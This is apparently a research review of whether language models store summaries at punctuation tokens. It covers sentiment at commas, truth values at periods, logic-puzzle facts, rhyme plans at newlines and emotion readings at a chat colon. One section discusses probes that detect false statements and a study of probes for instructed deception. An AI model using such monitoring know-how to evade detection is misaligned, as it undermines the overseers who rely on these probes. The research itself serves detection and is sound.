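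Another concern is that, for these tests, Tigges and colleagues found the direction by fitting it through patching, a method called Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which they acknowledge can overfit or push activations outside their normal range. DAS gives much stronger results than simpler methods. In Pythia-1.4b, on 460 pairs of phrases from the treebank, patching along the DAS direction in one layer reversed the answer in 53.5% of cases, against 16.8% for a direction from logistic regression and 14.8% for one from clustering. Some of that advantage may come from quirks of the model. But DAS had learned its direction from a few invented reviews, so its success on real ones is evidence against severe overfitting. Versions with two and three dimensions did worse on the real phrases (49.0% and 39.4%), which suggests that the additional dimensions mostly fitted the invented data.

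A single direction may also miss some of the sentiment information in a model. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, compared positive and negative descriptions of the same events in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They found a sentiment direction that worked across different tones and audiences. When they removed it, the typical difference between the models' representations of a positive and a negative text kept 83% to 91% of its length. Some of the remainder reflected tone and audience. The length of a difference doesn't show how much a model uses it, but the finding makes it likely that removing one direction leaves some sentiment information in place.

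Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that information can survive the ablation of the direction a probe reads. Suppose a layer stores the same value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction gives $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a newly trained one recovers $y$ from the second copy. Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking bracket depth, where new probes regained the original accuracy after the ablation. A fall in performance after an ablation therefore shows that the model was using that direction, but not that the information was gone or that the model couldn't do without the direction.

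Replacing the whole comma vector with an average addresses most of these concerns for the commas themselves. This test uses no learned direction, so overfitting can't explain its result. It also leaves no second copy of the sentiment at the commas, because every comma then has the same vector in a given layer, regardless of the review. It does about as much damage as removing the sentiment direction there (19 points against 18, and 17% of the logit difference against 18%). The simplest explanation is that nearly everything the model uses from the commas in this task lies along that one direction. However, the published figures are only totals, so the two ablations could have changed the answers to different reviews.

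These concerns still apply to the 71% figure for all tokens. If that ablation missed some of the sentiment, the true total is higher than 71% and commas account for less than a quarter of it.

Self-repair, in which other parts of the model take over from a damaged one, would bias the results the other way. Tigges and colleagues list it among the possible reasons why their interventions don't account for all of the model's performance. They also don't mention freezing the attention weights in the film-review experiment, so later heads may have been able to draw more from the words once the commas were uninformative. If so, the commas could contribute more in normal operation than the 18% suggests. But some of the loss could be what Li and Janson call spoofing, since using the average comma vector gives a strongly negative review a comma with average sentiment. The published figures don't show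 which of these biases is larger.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have repeated the comma-only ablation on film reviews. Two other studies looked at where in a text the sentiment or emotion has its effect, and neither provides much evidence that models rely on punctuation. In GPT-2, Hatua patched sentiment words and other words in 2,000 pairs of sentences and found a stronger effect at the sentiment words, especially in the early layers. One would expect this in early layers, where attention hasn't yet moved much information between tokens. Hatua also didn't separate punctuation from the other tokens.

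*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the prediction that the last token of the text being judged would be especially important in Llama 3.2 1B. The signal grew steadily towards the end of the whole prompt, with no clear peak where the text ended. This counts somewhat against the idea that models generally summarize a text on its final token. It is weaker evidence about commas, which the study didn't examine separately, and a model this small may behave differently from the larger ones in the party-story replications. Chauhan and colleagues erased punctuation on its own, but in logic problems rather than film reviews.

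## Do periods also carry facts, rules and truth values?

A model can copy sentiment from a single word such as "hates", but no single word makes "The city of Chicago is in Canada" false. To judge that sentence, the model has to combine the city, the country and what it learned about both in training, and "Canada" is the first position where it can do so. If the period after "Canada" then holds the result, punctuation can store conclusions as well as copied information. A model that answers logic puzzles from the periods needs still more information there, including who has which property and which rules apply.

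### Patching true and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for truth values in Meta's open LLaMA-2 models. Their prompt gives two labeled examples, one placing Tokyo in Japan (TRUE) and one placing Hanoi in Poland (FALSE), and ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second version replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true. They patched the residual stream from the Toronto version into the Chicago version, one position and one layer at a time, and recorded the logit difference between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

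In the 13-billion-parameter model, patches had a strong effect in three places. At the name of the city, the activations probably represent Chicago or Toronto. At the end of the prompt, they already encode the answer, and decoding them directly gives words like "true". The third place, between these two, is the last word of the statement and the period after it. Both prompts have the same country and period, so any difference in the activations there must come from the name of the city.

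The period could still hold only the identity of the city rather than a truth value, with a later layer comparing the city with Canada. To test for truth, Marks and Tegmark averaged the activations at the period over many true statements and subtracted the average over false ones. They added this vector to the activations at the last word and the period of new false statements, and subtracted it from those of new true ones. The new statements were about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", while the vector came from statements about other subjects, such as cities. A vector that represented only matches between cities and countries should have failed on these statements.

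They measured how much of the normal gap between true and false statements the intervention closed:

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

NIE stands for normalized indirect effect. $PD$ is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the superscripts mark true (+) and false (−) statements, and the asterisk marks the value after the intervention. Suppose $PD$ is normally −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones. If the intervention raises it to +0.3 for the false ones, the NIE is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

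| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

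The top row is strong evidence that these positions hold something the model uses to judge truth, but the bottom row makes it harder to say what. The direction in the bottom row closed up to 70% of the gap, even though it came from text that isn't factual and separates likely endings from unlikely ones. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so some of the effect could come from making a statement seem more or less plausible.

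Plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't reliably separate true statements from false ones. In negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the false ending is often more likely, and a probe for probable text does worse than chance on such statements. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on true and false statements transferred much better between subjects. But they ran the intervention only on the Spanish statements without negation, where truth and plausibility are hardest to tell apart.

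The intervention also changed the last word and the period together, so it doesn't measure the period's effect separately. The evidence for the period comes from patching single positions, which showed that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models hold information about the whole statement at the closing punctuation. In the 70-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark found this pattern for cities but not for Spanish translations, yet their intervention still worked on Spanish translations. Both results can be true because the intervention also covered the last word, and because a model might respond to a truth value at a position where it doesn't normally store one.

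A result from Marks and Tegmark fits the idea that punctuation is useful because it has little meaning of its own. When they plotted activations at the period, true statements separated clearly from false ones. At the last word, the main differences sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, all statements ending in "China" formed one cluster, whether they were true or false. They made these plots without the labeled examples, so the truth information is at the period even when the prompt doesn't call for a true-or-false judgment.

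*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model would encode truth values. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so tracking whether the text has been accurate so far helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial data with this property first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements along a direction in its representations. This may explain why a model would store a truth value where later tokens can access it, but not why it would store it at the period rather than at some other position.

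Du, Li and colleagues (2025) later reused the patching design in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, but their results leave the role of the period open. They tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on pairs of statements that differ only in their subject. Patches had a strong effect at the subject, the object (here the country) and the last token of the prompt. They didn't report a strong effect at the period, but their plots set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero, which would hide a moderate one. Marks and Tegmark had also grouped the period with the last word of the statement, which is usually the object. As of December 2026, the causal evidence that the period itself carries truth values still comes mainly from LLaMA-2.

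### Which token should a truth or deception probe read?

Most researchers who train a probe to detect false statements give it the last token's vector. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that the last token can attend to everything before it. In a complete sentence, that token is normally the period.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, reject the assumption that the period at the end of a statement must carry a truth signal. At the period in "Boston is in the US.", the model has access to the whole sentence, but it may not have carried a truth signal that far. They would rather look at "US", where the statement becomes true or false. Their probe, sAwMIL, examines every token in the sentence and learns which ones are informative. It also has a third category for statements that the model has no basis for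 classing as true or false, such as claims about invented cities.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared sAwMIL with several last-token probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes with only two labels, "true" and "false", did worst, often confidently assigning a truth value to statements about things that don't exist. But a three-way classifier applied only to the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on the kind of statement it was trained on. It fell behind on new subjects and when applied to every token in the sentence. The drop across all tokens isn't surprising, because the classifier was trained only on final tokens. So the period holds a usable signal in these models, and much of the weakness of earlier probes came from forcing every statement into two categories. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether their directions affect what the model writes, but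 they intervened just before the country name, so that test doesn't show whether models use the period.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares using only the last token's probe score with averaging the scores over all tokens and with taking the highest score. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. For truthfulness in a LLaMA model, its score ranked a random true text above a random false one 95.7% of the time. Averaging lowered this by 1.6 points, and taking the highest score lowered it by 5.1. But the comparison is biased toward the last token, because the probe's direction came from last tokens in every case. For sentiment, averaging did no worse than the last token, perhaps because a review expresses sentiment throughout.

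Whether the last token is a period seems to matter little for truth directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) took a prompt that asks whether a statement is correct and changed its final token from a colon to a period. The truth directions found at the two tokens were very similar, especially in later layers. This suggests that the token's position after the whole statement is what matters, and that many tokens there could carry the truth signal. In question answering, the signal can be concentrated in the exact words of the answer, according to earlier work cited in *Not One Belief* (2026).

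The choice of tokens hardly affects how well probes detect deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to tell whether a model was instructed to be honest or deceptive. Each probe used the first 5 or 10 tokens of the response, all but the last 5 or 10, or only the formatting tokens that mark turns in a chat. This choice explained 0.6% of the variance in performance in Gemma 2 9B and 0.3% in Llama 3.3 70B, while the wording of the instructions explained about 71% in both.

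The causal mask may explain the contrast with truth. An instruction to deceive comes before the response, so every token in the response can attend to it, but the truth of a statement isn't settled until the statement is nearly complete. Natarajan and colleagues relied on this difference when they left out the last five tokens in their main experiments. They wanted the probe to learn about intent, so they gave it the tokens in "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the claim true or false. None of their options used the closing punctuation alone.

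### RuleTaker puzzles in three models

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson published the RuleTaker dataset in 2020 to test whether transformers can apply rules stated in plain English. A very short puzzle might be "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The possible answers are true, false and unknown. Unlike the statements about cities, these puzzles can't be answered from general knowledge, so the model has to take every fact from the prompt.

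In *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (2024), Chauhan and Geiger trained GPT-2 small further on these puzzles and found that it gathers crucial information about sentences and rules at the periods. Chauhan and colleagues then compared GPT-2 small with the code model DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B. All three did badly without further training, and giving them examples in the prompt hardly helped.

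Chauhan and colleagues ran necessity and sufficiency tests on the periods and the question mark, setting the output of one layer at a time to zero. They also replaced the activation at the first period with one from a different puzzle.

| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | All weights | Small added matrices (LoRA) | Small added matrices (LoRA) |
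| Accuracy before and after | 27%, 96% | 44%, 93% | 45%, 96% |
| Layers where periods and question mark are sufficient | 7 to 11 | First and last | 12, 15 and 17 |
| Layers where they are both necessary and sufficient | 5 of 12 | 1 of 24 | None |
| Swap of the first period | Peak at layer 4 | About 60% at layer 4, about 20% elsewhere | Almost no effect |

GPT-2 appears to depend heavily on punctuation, DeepSeek-Coder slightly and Gemma not at all. But the tests behind the third and fourth rows are weaker than they look, and the swap in the last row is more informative.

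### Is the question mark special, or just last?

The prompt gives the facts and rules first and then the question, so it ends with a question mark. A model of this kind normally produces its answer from the last position. Chauhan and colleagues don't specify where they read the answer, but the question mark is the natural place given their format.

If they read the model's answer at the question mark, part of the result follows from the architecture. Layer 11 is GPT-2's last, so no attention head remains after it to move information between tokens. Erasing all the other tokens there can't change the answer, and erasing the question mark always removes it. The question mark would therefore be necessary and sufficient in the last layer of any such model, even one that never stored anything on punctuation. The same is likely true in the layers just before it, since the model has to move the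 answer to the last position at some point.

When tested separately in GPT-2, the question mark alone is both necessary and sufficient in the last five layers (7 to 11), the same layers where periods and the question mark together pass both tests. The "five of twelve" figure therefore mostly reflects the end of the prompt. One could test this by putting a neutral word after the question mark and seeing whether the effect moves to that word.

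DeepSeek-Coder doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because its punctuation is sufficient in the last layer but not necessary there. Erasing the question mark should make the model give the same answer to every puzzle, and that answer would be right for some of them. Chauhan and colleagues don't say how far accuracy has to fall before they call a token necessary, so they might not have counted an accuracy near 44%, the model's accuracy before training, as low.

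### What the tests show about the periods

In GPT-2, the periods alone are necessary in layers 0 to 4 but not sufficient there. This erasure result is the most relevant to summaries because the periods come well before the end of the prompt, but another result makes it hard to interpret.

Accuracy is high when the experimenters keep only the question mark at layer 4, but low when they keep everything except the periods. The question mark is kept in both cases, so a lack of information can't explain the lower accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they erased the periods, kept the question mark and varied how many of the other tokens they kept. Accuracy was high when they kept one in 15 and fell as they kept more, up to four in five.

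This looks more like spoofing than deletion. Li and Janson use "spoofing" for an ablation that gives later layers misleading input. Erased tokens still take part in attention because the softmax gives some weight to every token the mask allows, so the later layers receive a mixture of real and blank tokens that never occurred in training. The low accuracy at layer 4 therefore isn't good evidence that the periods held facts the model couldn't get elsewhere. The periods might still be essential in layers 0 to 3, where Chauhan and colleagues don't report the same contradiction, but the method has the same weakness there.

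The high accuracy at layer 7 when every token except the periods is erased is even stranger. Chauhan and colleagues propose that information can pass from the periods to the question mark around this layer. Yet the periods come before the question, so the causal mask prevents them from containing anything about it. The later layers should therefore have no information about whether the puzzle asks about Harry or someone else. The model could do well only if the facts and rules make one answer much more likely whatever the question is, or if the prompts differ from the published format, for instance by having a period after the question. Chauhan and colleagues don't discuss this problem.

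### Moving a fact by swapping a period

Swapping activations between prompts avoids most of the trouble with blank tokens, because each activation comes from a normal run of the model. Chauhan and colleagues might start with a puzzle that begins "Dave is nice" and replace the activation at its first period with one from a puzzle that begins "Ben is purple". They then ask whether Ben is purple. The prompt doesn't mention Ben until the question, so a model that answers "true" must have got the fact from the period. They count how often the model gives the answer that fits the other puzzle.

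In DeepSeek-Coder, this happens in just over 20% of cases at the early layers, about 60% at layer 4 and about 20% after that. The 20% is probably a baseline. In the last layers, a change at an early period can no longer reach the end of the prompt, so the remaining matches must be answers the model would have given anyway. If so, the swap at layer 4 changes the answer in roughly 40% of cases. This is the study's best evidence that a period can hold a fact, which requires both the name and the property and not just a single value, as for sentiment.

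When Chauhan and colleagues swapped all the words of the first sentence but not its period, the success rate started high and then fell sharply. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek-Coder, the fall coincides with the peak at the period. They infer that the model moves the contents of the sentence to the period in the first four layers. The timing supports this, but they report no swap at the word after the period, so the same information might have been available there too. They also expected either a success rate that stayed high or periods that became more necessary over the first four layers, and found neither. A peak only one layer wide would mean that later tokens read the fact almost as soon as it reached the period. The second sentence and its period showed a similar pattern.

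To test rules, Chauhan and colleagues mostly swapped activations at words rather than at periods. In sentences of the form "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the activation at "happy" with one for another adjective. In GPT-2, the swap worked in about 50% of cases in the first layer and about 5% by layer 6. In the two other models, the success rate started at 30% and 25% and fell at around layers 4 and 7. Each model has evidently used or copied the word by the layer where the rate falls, but the experiment doesn't show where the information went, so it can't confirm that the period holds the rule.

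For rules of the form "All blue things are nice", by contrast, the success rate never fell below about 40% in any layer of any model, which Chauhan and colleagues take as a sign that the models keep returning to the word. But as before, a swap at an earlier word in the last layer can't affect the answer, because no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. The 40% in the last layer must therefore be the rate of coincidental matches, and a rate that stays at that level across layers is evidence that the swap has no effect. Measuring how often the models give the expected answer without any swap would settle the question.

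In an appendix, Chauhan and colleagues tested whether the boundary has to be a period. They marked the end of the first sentence with a newline or the word "END" instead and repeated the swap in all three models. This is a good test because a strong effect at "END" would point to the position after a sentence as the cause, rather than punctuation. But they published the results only as curves for each layer, without stating values or discussing them, so the appendix adds little to the case for either explanation.

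### Why would GPT-2 differ from the other two?

The most obvious difference is in how the models learned the task. Chauhan and colleagues updated all of GPT-2's weights, while DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma got low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one, so their product can change what the layer does in only a few directions. Full training has more freedom to build a new route through the periods that end each fact in these puzzles. The LoRA models also reached over 90% accuracy, but they may have had to rely more on routes they already had.

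Some evidence indicates that GPT-2's reliance on periods came from this training. In the movie-review circuit, GPT-2 small, which had no such training, stored its summary at the noun "movie" rather than at the punctuation. The tasks are very different, so this is only suggestive. Training GPT-2 with LoRA, or the other two models in full, would test this directly and would take little compute at these sizes.

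Chauhan and colleagues propose other explanations, which they call speculative. One is that a model with a short context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) has more reason to compress early. They rank GPT-2's window as the shortest, followed by DeepSeek-Coder's and then Gemma's, but their own table lists about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 8,000 for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder, with the longest window, therefore showed a clear effect at the period, while Gemma showed almost none. Tigges and colleagues had suggested the opposite relationship, that summaries matter more in models that handle longer texts.

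The other proposal is that Gemma differs because it learned by distillation, in which a small model trains on the output probabilities of a larger one. It isn't certain that this applies to the model they tested. They name Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, but they report nothing above layer 17. The original Gemma 2B has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, and Google didn't describe it as a distilled model. The researchers may have tested that older model, or they may have tested Gemma 2 2B and left out the higher layers.

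In the party stories, patching the commas and periods had a sizeable effect on sentiment in both Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b, so Gemma models do use punctuation in some tasks. The lack of an effect on logic puzzles could therefore come from the task, the training or the choice of the first period as the target. The three models also differ in size, training data and architecture, so comparing one model of each kind can't isolate a cause. In their 2025 preprint, Chauhan and colleagues note that they tested the period and the question mark separately only in GPT-2. Repeating that test in the other two models would at least show whether periods played any part in the few layers where punctuation was sufficient.

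## Do newlines hold plans for the text that follows?

The commas and periods in the earlier experiments hold information about the text before them. A newline could also hold a plan for the text after it. In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line restricts how the second line can end, and the newline is the last token before the second line begins. If a model picks a rhyming word at the newline, it can write the second line to lead up to that word.

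*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. First, an internal representation of the future word must cause the model to write that word. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that the word fits. The alternative is improvisation, in which the model selects a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line.

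### Rabbits and habits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that represents the model's activity as features (30 million in this case), each of which ideally responds to one concept. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line.

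The researchers then suppressed these two features and added one for "green", intervening at one token at a time. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that this affected the final word only when they intervened at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "His hunger was a powerful habit", which the model wrote when "rabbit" was suppressed. Both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions therefore seem to hold in this model, at least sometimes.

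The Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the transcoder may have missed the features. Maar and colleagues point out that the analysis left out the activations at the last word of the first line. The test of different positions used features for whole words such as "rabbit", so it doesn't rule out that later tokens also get the sound of "grab it" directly from "it". The model and the transcoder are private, so outside researchers have had to look for the same pattern in open models.

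### Patching one position at a time

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families on pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the first lines are "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and both prompts start the second line with "and hoped that". Ma and Rui copied the residual stream at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and let the model finish the line. In one successful case, the model completed it as "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

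The corrupt rhyme rate is the share of completions that rhyme with the word from the other prompt. Each rate is based on 100 lines, with 20 completions sampled for each of five pairs of prompts.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline in a single layer gave a peak rate of 0.63 at layer 33, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78. The interval is wide because the rates for the five pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. No other model showed a clear effect at the newline in any layer. The table gives the rates when Ma and Rui patched a position in all layers at once, which avoids picking the best layer.

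| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

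Patching the rhyme word works in most of the models. It does little in the two smallest Qwen3 models, probably because small Qwen3 models often fail to rhyme, as Hanna and Ameisen found. The 7% rate from patching the newline in three Qwen3 models could be coincidental rhymes, since Ma and Rui give no rate for unpatched runs to compare it with. But with only five pairs, the intervals for the single-layer peaks in Qwen3 reach as high as 0.21, so a small real effect is possible.

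The two rates for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100% because the newline gets its information from the rhyme word, so patching the word in an early layer also changes what the newline later takes from it. Around layer 30, the effect of patching the word drops sharply and the effect of patching the newline rises, which suggests that most of the copying is finished by then. Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. The heads' three highest attention weights from the newline to the rhyme word are about 0.95 to 0.99. Patching the route through all five heads gave a rate of 57%, or 90% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer. Patching only the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing.

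In Gemma-3-27B, the comma that ends the first line is a separate token between the rhyme word and the newline. Both the comma and the newline can attend to the rhyme word, but patching the comma had almost no effect in any layer, so being the first token after the phrase is not enough for a token to hold the plan. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the comma and the newline form a single token, so a plan stored on a separate comma can't explain the weak results in those families.

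### Size doesn't predict which models use the newline

Among the Gemma-3 models, only the largest showed the effect, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger and didn't. Maar and colleagues steered 23 open models by adding the average difference between activations for two rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" and words ending in "-ee". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B is another exception to the trend with size, because it is older and smaller than Gemma-3-12B, where Ma and Rui's patch at the newline gave a rate of zero.

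Both models showed the effect with and without instruction tuning, so learning to act as a chat assistant doesn't explain it. Both belong to Google's Gemma series, but several other Gemma models don't show the effect. Jacopin patched the newline in Gemma 2 2B at every layer, and the second line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch. That difference could be due to chance, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

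Another of Jacopin's experiments shows how an effect at a newline can look like planning when it isn't. Adding a feature for "around" at the newline in Gemma 2 2B made "around" the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out". The newline was the last token of the prompt, so the intervention acted directly on the next word and had faded by the end of the line. Ma and Rui's prompts avoid this problem because they fix the first few words of the second line, so the change of rhyme in Gemma-3-27B must have come from information that was still available several tokens later.

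### A probe can find a rhyme that patching doesn't

Ma and Rui also trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activations of a single token, either the newline or the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the newline's advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. The advantage was also clearly above zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the newline had almost no effect.

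The newline may hold a copy of the sound of "fright" that nothing later uses. The probe may also produce the rhyme itself, by learning which words usually rhyme with "fright". Hanna and Ameisen make a similar point with a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict the model's future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

Patching could also miss a newline that the model uses, because the original rhyme word is still in the prompt and may outweigh the patched newline. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both in Gemma-3-27B. The model still rhymed well with either one blocked and failed only with both blocked, so even in this model the newline isn't necessary for rhyming. Ma and Rui's result shows that the newline's content usually prevails when it conflicts with the rhyme word. Blocking only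 the rhyme word in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B would test whether their newlines can support a rhyme without it.

### Is it a plan or a copy of the last word's sound?

Patching "fear" into "fright" changes the rhyme whether the newline holds a chosen word, such as "appear", or just the sound of "fear". To distinguish these possibilities, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. Steering at the newline changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme families had. This result comes from a single test line, but it suggests that the newline in these models mainly holds the rhyme family, with less information about the particular word than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

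A feature in Gemma 2 9B provides better evidence that the newline does more than copy the last word. The feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was also active at the newline after the first line but not at the newline after the second. Both newlines follow a word with the same sound, so copying should have activated the feature at both, but only the first newline comes before a line that has to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at newlines, which fits the failure of newline steering in that model.

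Maar and colleagues also identified two heads in Gemma 2 9B that read the information. From the second line, these heads attend to both the rhyme word and the newline. Steering at the newline changed the model's preferred continuation partway through the second line. After a first line ending in "brick", for example, the preferred continuation changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Setting only these two heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in four couplets.

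Qwen3 models seem to get the rhyme later. Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of the second line and make the model attend back to the end of the first, where it picks up the sound. Changing the rhyme features there produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models, which normally rhymed successfully around 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it any more likely, so there was little evidence that the models met the second condition for planning.

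Maar and colleagues are more positive about planning in general. They hid the first line, removed the last word of the second and asked each model to complete that line again. All 23 models produced the original kind of rhyme more often than chance. The two research teams measured different things, but this result suggests that a model can write towards a rhyme without storing it at the newline.

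### Paragraph breaks and the colon before a reply

A paragraph break can hold information about the paragraph that follows. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) saved Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream at the break between two paragraphs. They inserted it into a copy of the model with no preceding text and let the copy continue. The generated text scored 0.43 on a measure of similarity in meaning to the real next paragraph. The score was 0.20 without the saved residual stream and 0.50 when the copy was given the first five tokens of the real paragraph.

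In Gemma 2 9B, Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the transplant at different tokens around the break. Similarity to the second paragraph's topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model therefore seems to bring up the next topic only when that topic is needed. This may not involve much planning, because in a related experiment the prompt named both topics and their order. The transplant also shows only that a blank model can use the information at the break. In the original text, later tokens could still get the topic from the prompt.

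In a chat, the token just before a reply is often part of the formatting. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is the colon after "Assistant". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 171 emotion concepts from stories the model had written. They then measured activity along these directions in eight conversations where a suitable reply would differ in emotional tone from the user's message, including one where the user has just lost a job after 15 years and another where the user calls the last response useless.

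Readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the average readings over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the period near the end of the user's message. The colon and period readings had a correlation of only 0.11 with each other, so the colon readings didn't just reflect the user's tone. For instance, the "loving" direction was more active at the colon than in the user's message in all eight conversations.

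The colon also reflects details from much earlier in the message. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol. The dose was 1,000 milligrams in one and a dangerous 8,000 in the other. In the later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active for the larger dose, and the difference peaked at the colon.

These correlations don't show that the reply depends on the colon. The model produces the first word of its reply from that position, so the colon's activations should resemble the start of the reply even if no later token reads them. Sofroniew and colleagues changed Claude's stated preferences by adding emotion directions, but they added them at the words describing an activity, not at the colon. To test whether the rest of the reply depends on the colon, researchers could hold the first few words of the reply fixed and patch the colon's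 activations, as Ma and Rui did with their couplets.

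## How much of the preceding text does a punctuation token hold, and why there?

Patching for sentiment, truth or rhyme can locate only the information that differs between two prompts. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) took a more general measurement by trying to reconstruct all of the preceding text from a single token's activations. Punctuation marks and determiners (words such as "the" and "a") gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave the worst.

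### Reconstructing text from one token

Suppose the token is the comma in "John hates parties, and avoids them". Razzhigaev and colleagues run the model on the text and save the comma's hidden state (its vector in the residual stream) after every layer. A linear layer $f$ pools these vectors into one, and a small two-layer network $g$ turns the result into a single embedding:

$$e_i = g(f([h_i^1, h_i^2, \dots, h_i^L]))$$

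A copy of the original model receives only this embedding and has to generate "John hates parties". Training adjusts the linear layer, the small network and the copy, using random fragments of simple stories, textbooks and code. The score for token $i$ is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it. A lower score means a better reconstruction. If the copy gave "John", "hates" and "parties" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, their product would be 0.02 and $C$ would be about 3.9.

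The researchers scored tokens in random fragments of Wikipedia articles, using models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. In every model, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average scores and nouns had some of the highest.

Determiners evidently hold a lot of context, which fits the idea that a token with little meaning of its own has more room for information about other tokens. It fits less well with the idea that models store a summary at the end of a phrase, because a determiner usually comes at the beginning. In "John hates the parties", the vector at "the" can include information about John and hating but not about parties.

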